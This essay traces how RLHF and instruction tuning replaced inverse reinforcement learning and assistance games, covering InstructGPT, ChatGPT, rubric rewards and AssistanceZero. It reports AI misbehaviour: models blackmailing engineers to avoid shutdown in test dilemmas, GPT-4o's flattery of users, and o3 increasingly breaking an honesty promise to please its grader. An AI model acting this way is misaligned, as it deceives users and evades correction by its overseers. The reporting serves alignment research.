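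"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and judging the tone of a review, and used ten templates for each, most of them describing the task in different words. To test the model on one type of task, the researchers trained it on the others. Their 137-billion-parameter model, FLAN, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither saw worked examples in the prompt. The same training without the instructions gave much weaker results. But in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, instruction tuning made performance on new types of task worse.

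OpenAI combined example answers with comparisons. Christiano left the company at the start of 2021 and Jan Leike took over his team, while Ryan Lowe led the effort to bring the method into OpenAI's products. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the data. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine of the models' answers, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt for training the reward model. RL then used 31,000 prompts without human labels.

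People preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The largest InstructGPT model, which was the same size as GPT-3, did better still:

| 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT compared with | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN datasets | 78% |
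| GPT-3 fine-tuned only on example answers | 73% |

FLAN's datasets did poorly here partly because they focused on tasks such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

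InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and attributed them to unnamed experts. Ouyang and colleagues also specified whose preferences the model had learned. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, they followed OpenAI's instructions, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

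### Why language models tipped the balance

Human feedback and instruction tuning took over mainly because pretraining had already supplied much of what inverse reinforcement learning was supposed to infer. Five thousand human choices between samples are too few to teach a network what cheerful writing is, but they are enough to make a pretrained model that can already write cheerfully do so more often. InstructGPT likewise followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although its fine-tuning data contained very little of either.

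Some alignment researchers had not expected this knowledge to come so early. In 2016 Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a post about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked, argued that GPT-4 was already fairly good at it. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant even when their literal words said something else. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had not predicted such language ability so early. Researchers at MIRI replied, however, that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care about human values, and that an AI could know about them without caring. That reply concerns whether such systems are safe, so it doesn't weaken the explanation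 of why developers stopped needing to infer values from scratch.

Text is also relatively quick to judge, since a rater can read a whole answer in a minute or so. Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, and Stiennon and colleagues expected this advantage to be greater for tasks where good demonstrations take great skill or a long time. Their work on summaries still took raters thousands of hours, and they warned that the method becomes harder to apply when people can't easily tell whether an output is good.

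Finally, RLHF avoids the difficult planning under uncertainty that an assistance game requires. It needs only the Bradley-Terry formula as its human model, and each round of RL for InstructGPT consisted of one prompt and one answer. The 2017 experiment kept some explicit uncertainty by training several reward models and asking people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random. InstructGPT used a single reward model, which made the system much simpler but left out the uncertainty about human goals that gave the robot in the off-switch game a reason to defer.

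### How much was due to RLHF itself?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it attracted an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Many people credited RLHF, but Christiano disagreed in his 2023 retrospective and in the comments below it. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used only supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved. He had also seen comparisons of two earlier OpenAI models, which suggested that text-davinci-003, which used RLHF, was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, which used supervised fine-tuning.

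Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He argued that writing enough good dialogues would have taken much more work and given developers less control over what a chatbot says. Controversial remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. A few weeks later he cited Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which had become notorious for hostile replies. Outside observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka treated it as an example of what the next-best method produces.

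The Bing example is weak evidence, because nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. One commenter thought Microsoft had done the fine-tuning badly, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. The chatbot could also search the web, and some users planted pages to influence it. Christiano's comparison is also flawed, because the supervised model, text-davinci-002, had apparently learned from outputs that human reviewers rated highly. If so, both models benefited from human feedback, and the comparison shows only how much RL added.

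Raters preferred InstructGPT to the version trained only on example answers 73% of the time. However, InstructGPT had also received rankings for 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI did not test what the same effort put into more example answers would have achieved. Stiennon and colleagues named the lack of such a comparison as a limitation of their own study. RLHF clearly improved on training with the example answers available at the time, but these studies can't show whether more examples would have closed the gap. Both methods had people teach the model directly, so either one was a move away from IRL.

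### Training signals in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use human comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF as the standard procedure. But developers now combine human comparisons with other signals. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares several of these.

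One is AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. Developers can give this model written principles to apply, as Anthropic did in a 2022 method called Constitutional AI. Anthropic has since written a much longer document about the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training. According to *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode by Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), the document runs to about 20,000 words and Anthropic uses it in both supervised learning and RL.

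Explaining principles can work better than training a model on the right behaviour alone. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up on the finding that models from several companies sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. In experiments on older Claude models, training on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also helped.

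For mathematics and programming, developers often use rewards that a program computes by comparing the model's answer with a known solution or running the code the model wrote. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, showed that RL on such rewards can produce strong reasoning. These rewards require no model of human choice, but they work only where a computer can check whether an answer is right.

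For more open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of explicit criteria. A language model judges an answer on each criterion, and the results are combined into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that the outcome depends heavily on how good the judging model is. Even for a mathematics problem with a known solution, developers have to decide whether to reward anything besides correctness, such as clarity or brevity.

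## What became of the earlier programme and its researchers?

By 2022, RLHF had become the default, and many of the researchers who had worked on IRL and assistance games were studying other problems. Two of them, Lawrence Chan and Rohin Shah, have explained what they now think of the earlier work.

Chan joined Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) as an intern in the summer of 2017. His project with Hadfield-Menell dropped the assumption in assistance games that people know their own reward function from the start, which is unrealistic because people can't be sure they like durian, for example, until they try it. In a 2026 post-mortem, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan describes studying a simple game in which a person repeatedly suggests one of several actions, a robot takes that action or a different one, and the person finds out how good the result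 was. His main theorem was that a robot that ignores the person's learning can do badly however long the game lasts, because it may stop the person from finding out what they like. For example, a robot that always orders whatever a diner has asked for most often may keep the diner from ever trying a better dish.

This game was much harder to solve than the original. In CIRL the robot needs a probability for each possible value of the human's reward parameters, but in Chan's game it needs probabilities for everything the human might currently believe about the rewards. Chan avoided this difficulty by training a neural network with RL against five simple simulated humans.

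Looking back, he thinks nobody in AI safety really built on the paper, mainly because assistance games never caught on. He considers them too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings, and not very fruitful as theory. His paper is a fair example of both problems, since it proved that people's learning can matter but used no data from real people and left open how to build the idea into a practical system.

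Shah's criticism is milder. CHAI's profile of him, *Rohin Shah*, describes an interest in specifying good behaviour by means other than reward functions. His doctoral dissertation at Berkeley was about inferring preferences from the state of the world. People arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so an unbroken vase in a busy room is evidence that they don't want it broken. He had moved to DeepMind's safety team by January 2021, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021).

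Shah divides alignment into two questions: what an AI system should do, and how to make it do that. Assistance games answer the first by proposing that AI systems should behave like assistants. Deep learning is an answer to the second, so researchers can use it to solve assistance games, as Shah and several colleagues at CHAI did. He considers the second question more pressing and spends most of his time on it. In an interview that Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said that in practice the company's Gemini model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as speaking several languages and running fast. He said a change meant to make the model safer can unexpectedly damage something else.

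Shah also called chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude "very assistance-flavored", and counted this as a successful prediction. But he doubted that the work on CIRL had done much to cause it, which in hindsight makes the research look less useful. The dates fit this view, since Christiano already favoured training on people's ratings in 2015, a year before the first paper on CIRL. Shah did credit Russell's centre with a lot of early work on RLHF.

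Hadfield-Menell is now an associate professor at MIT. His page there, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, describes research on the internals of AI models, robust learning from human feedback and the social structures needed to oversee AI. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the papers on CIRL and the off switch, is director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and an associate professor at Berkeley, according to *Anca Dragan*, a profile by the research organisation FAR.AI.

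Owain Evans, who wrote the 2017 critique of IRL with Jacob Steinhardt, runs a research group called Truthful AI. His website, *Owain Evans*, lists publications on inferring preferences up to 2017 and later work on whether language models tell the truth and how narrow training can make them misbehave broadly. He doesn't explain the change there. He lists Steinhardt as working at Berkeley and Transluce, an AI research lab, and Ryan Carey, who criticised the off-switch result, as working at the trading firm Optiver. Russell still works on assistance games.

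### How sharp was the break?

RLHF and IRL are closely related. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of human behaviour can be treated as a choice from a set of options that gives evidence about the reward. Someone demonstrating a task chooses one way of doing it over all the others, and a rater chooses between two clips or two answers. Someone who pushes a robot's arm away or switches the robot off prefers doing so to letting it carry on. The noisy-rationality formula applies to all of these choices, and only the set of options changes. In this framework, training a reward model on comparisons is reward inference with an unusually simple set of options.

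Some researchers also apply IRL to language models more directly. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) used example answers to infer a reward that people can inspect. They described each answer by eight numbers, which covered its helpfulness, harmlessness, length and mix of topics. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the example answers from the model's own. The reward is log D, where D is the probability the classifier gives that an answer is one of the examples, so the model gets a higher reward for answers that resemble the examples in these eight respects. As the model improved, they retrained the classifier on its latest answers.

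They tested the method on a model with 3 billion parameters, using 4,000 example answers. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model beat its original version in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. Adding RL on the inferred reward raised this to 85.8%. Rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness directly instead gave 73.8%, which suggests that the classifier had learned something useful about how the examples combined these qualities. RL on the inferred reward without fine-tuning reached 72.1%, worse than fine-tuning alone, but with only 500 examples it did better, at 64.6% against 57.9%.

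Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the example answers in these tests, and another language model judged the results. The tests therefore show that a model can learn more from example answers through IRL than through imitation, but they don't test whether a machine can infer human values from human behaviour.

RLHF still lacks two features of an assistance game: joint action and lasting uncertainty about the goal. Raters judge outputs but don't act alongside the machine, and nothing in RLHF requires the finished assistant to keep track of what a particular user might want.

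### The case against human feedback

Defenders of assistance games think these differences cause real problems. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, make two main objections to RLHF in *AssistanceZero* (2025). The first is that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, so training can reward deception. In an assistance game, the machine's reward depends on the person's actual goal, so it gains no reward by fooling the person.

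Their second objection is that RLHF discourages clarifying questions, because it rewards single replies that raters like. Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a table for "next Friday", and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that they mean this week and a 40% chance that they mean the week after. If a correct booking scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1, the expected score is 0.9 for asking and 0.6 for guessing this week. An assistant that plans for the whole conversation will therefore ask, but a rater who sees only the next reply may well prefer a confident confirmation.

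An episode at OpenAI supports the first objection. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

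OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its explanation that the changes in the update had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have made the model too flattering. The episode shows that users' immediate approval is a poor guide to what is good for them. It is weaker evidence against careful comparisons by trained raters, since the clicks came from ordinary users and OpenAI had changed several things at once.

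*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment on what models learn to aim for. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training. They tested whether the model was trying to do what its developers intended or whatever its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, would reward. These aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers made them conflict. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped. They then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

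| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the RL run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the RL run | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding tests, where the conflict was over harmless matters such as quotation mark style. On average, the model increasingly sided with the grader as RL continued, although the strength of the trend varied between tests.

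This study used automated graders, so it provides no direct evidence about human raters. It does support the broader worry that RL teaches models to satisfy whatever scores them. But that worry also applies to assistance games if developers train a language model on one, because something has to score the model during training.

### AssistanceZero

These objections would matter less to developers if assistance games could not be solved at a useful scale. Earlier experiments had used small grid worlds and fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person can see the plan. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 20,000 possible actions and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players earn 1 point for each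 correct step, such as placing the right block or removing a wrong one, and lose 1 point for each incorrect step.

The researchers first tried PPO, a popular RL algorithm that Chan had also used for his much simpler game. PPO could easily build a house when given the plan. Without it, the standard version contributed nothing, and the best of several modified versions built only about 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy to learn from, because it depended on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and because a sensible guess about the plan could still be wrong. The clearest signal early in training was that placing blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

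Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero is given the rules, including how to determine who has won, but an assistant is given neither the person's plan nor their next actions. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both, and searches using the predictions. For every position in the space, the network estimates the probability of each type of block. If the probability that an empty position should contain wood is p, the expected reward on the next step for placing wood there is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is 0.6 at p = 0.8 and −0.2 at p = 0.4, so at 0.4 it is usually better to wait and watch the person a little longer.

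With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, and the person needed 158 building actions instead of the 200 they needed alone. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during play.

The simulated person has to resemble real people, which is the old problem of modelling humans. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with recordings of five people building houses. Two models assumed that people act nearly optimally, one of them by approximating noisy rationality. Both predicted people's actions badly and built far too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, when real people had finished 25%. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and finished 26% after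 three minutes and 91% after twenty, compared with 25% and 95% for real people.

The researchers used this combined model to train their final assistant, and compared it with an assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate a human expert. They also tested both assistants with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with the human expert, in random order.

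| Help | Share of the house the assistant built for the simulated person | Simulated person's actions | Real people's rating of helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 245 | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | | | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others itself.

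These results weaken Chan's argument that assistance games are too hard for complicated settings, but they don't show that the method is better than RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test. They explained that RLHF is usually designed for a single agent, that raters would struggle to judge individual moves such as a step to the left, and that supervised fine-tuning alone often comes close to RLHF in language models. These reasons are not entirely convincing, because Christiano and colleagues had avoided judging single moves by showing raters short clips, and raters clearly preferred InstructGPT to the version trained only on example answers.

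The supervised assistant also lacked a language model's main advantage, broad knowledge from pretraining. It had learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions, and the simulation was based on recordings of only five people. During training, the game could also check every block against the true plan, whereas conversations with a chatbot have no such plan.

### From Minecraft to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how developers could train a language model in the same way. Developers would collect descriptions of tasks people might want done. One language model would play a user with a given task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. The judge would know the task from the start, so deceiving the simulated user wouldn't help the assistant. For programming, the goal could be to pass a set of tests, some of them hidden from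 the user, which would reward the assistant for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed. This plan would reward clarifying questions, but its success would depend on how realistic the simulated user was and how hard the judge was to fool. The results for o3 are a reason for caution about the judge.

Hadfield-Menell's group has taken another route that leaves the language model's training unchanged. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* that language models often settle on an interpretation early in a conversation and fail to recover if it is wrong. Standard assistance games can't represent open-ended conversations well, because they assume a fixed goal from a known list. Someone planning a cake may begin by asking for ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12 people, and only later mention that it can't contain dairy.

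Ma and colleagues therefore let the set of goals grow and shrink during the conversation. Their system asks a language model to propose sets of goals in plain words and to compare them in pairs, judging which better fits what the user has said. A set's estimated success rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so three wins and one loss would give 75%. The system acts on the sets with high and reasonably certain rates, and can ask about the others. In tests on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming, it matched users' wishes better than systems that didn't track goals explicitly. The users were mostly simulated, and a language model did most of the judging, with some checks by people. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method finds the best solution, which would be intractable to compute.

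### New theory in 2026

Researchers have also continued to study how hard assistance games are to solve in principle. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) gives an exact solution for games in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step, and a robot can compute this solution while it is running. For assistance games in general, planning over everything the robot might believe still takes too long.

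Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, obtained broader results in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026). They studied a game that repeats for many rounds. In each round the human sees a preference, which may change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. Even small games have too many pairs of policies to find the best by trying them all. With 10 possible preferences and 10 actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs.

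They found efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Ignoring constants and logarithms, any shortfall below that level shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. If the two players agree in advance on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/2). After 10,000 rounds, these factors are 0.1 and 0.01.

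Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every game unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. This limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant can still do better in games with helpful structure, such as building ordinary houses.

The guarantee holds only if the human follows one of the algorithms too, much as the original analysis of CIRL required one planner to choose both players' policies. The algorithms also take longer to run as the number of possible preferences grows, which makes them unusable for a game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals.
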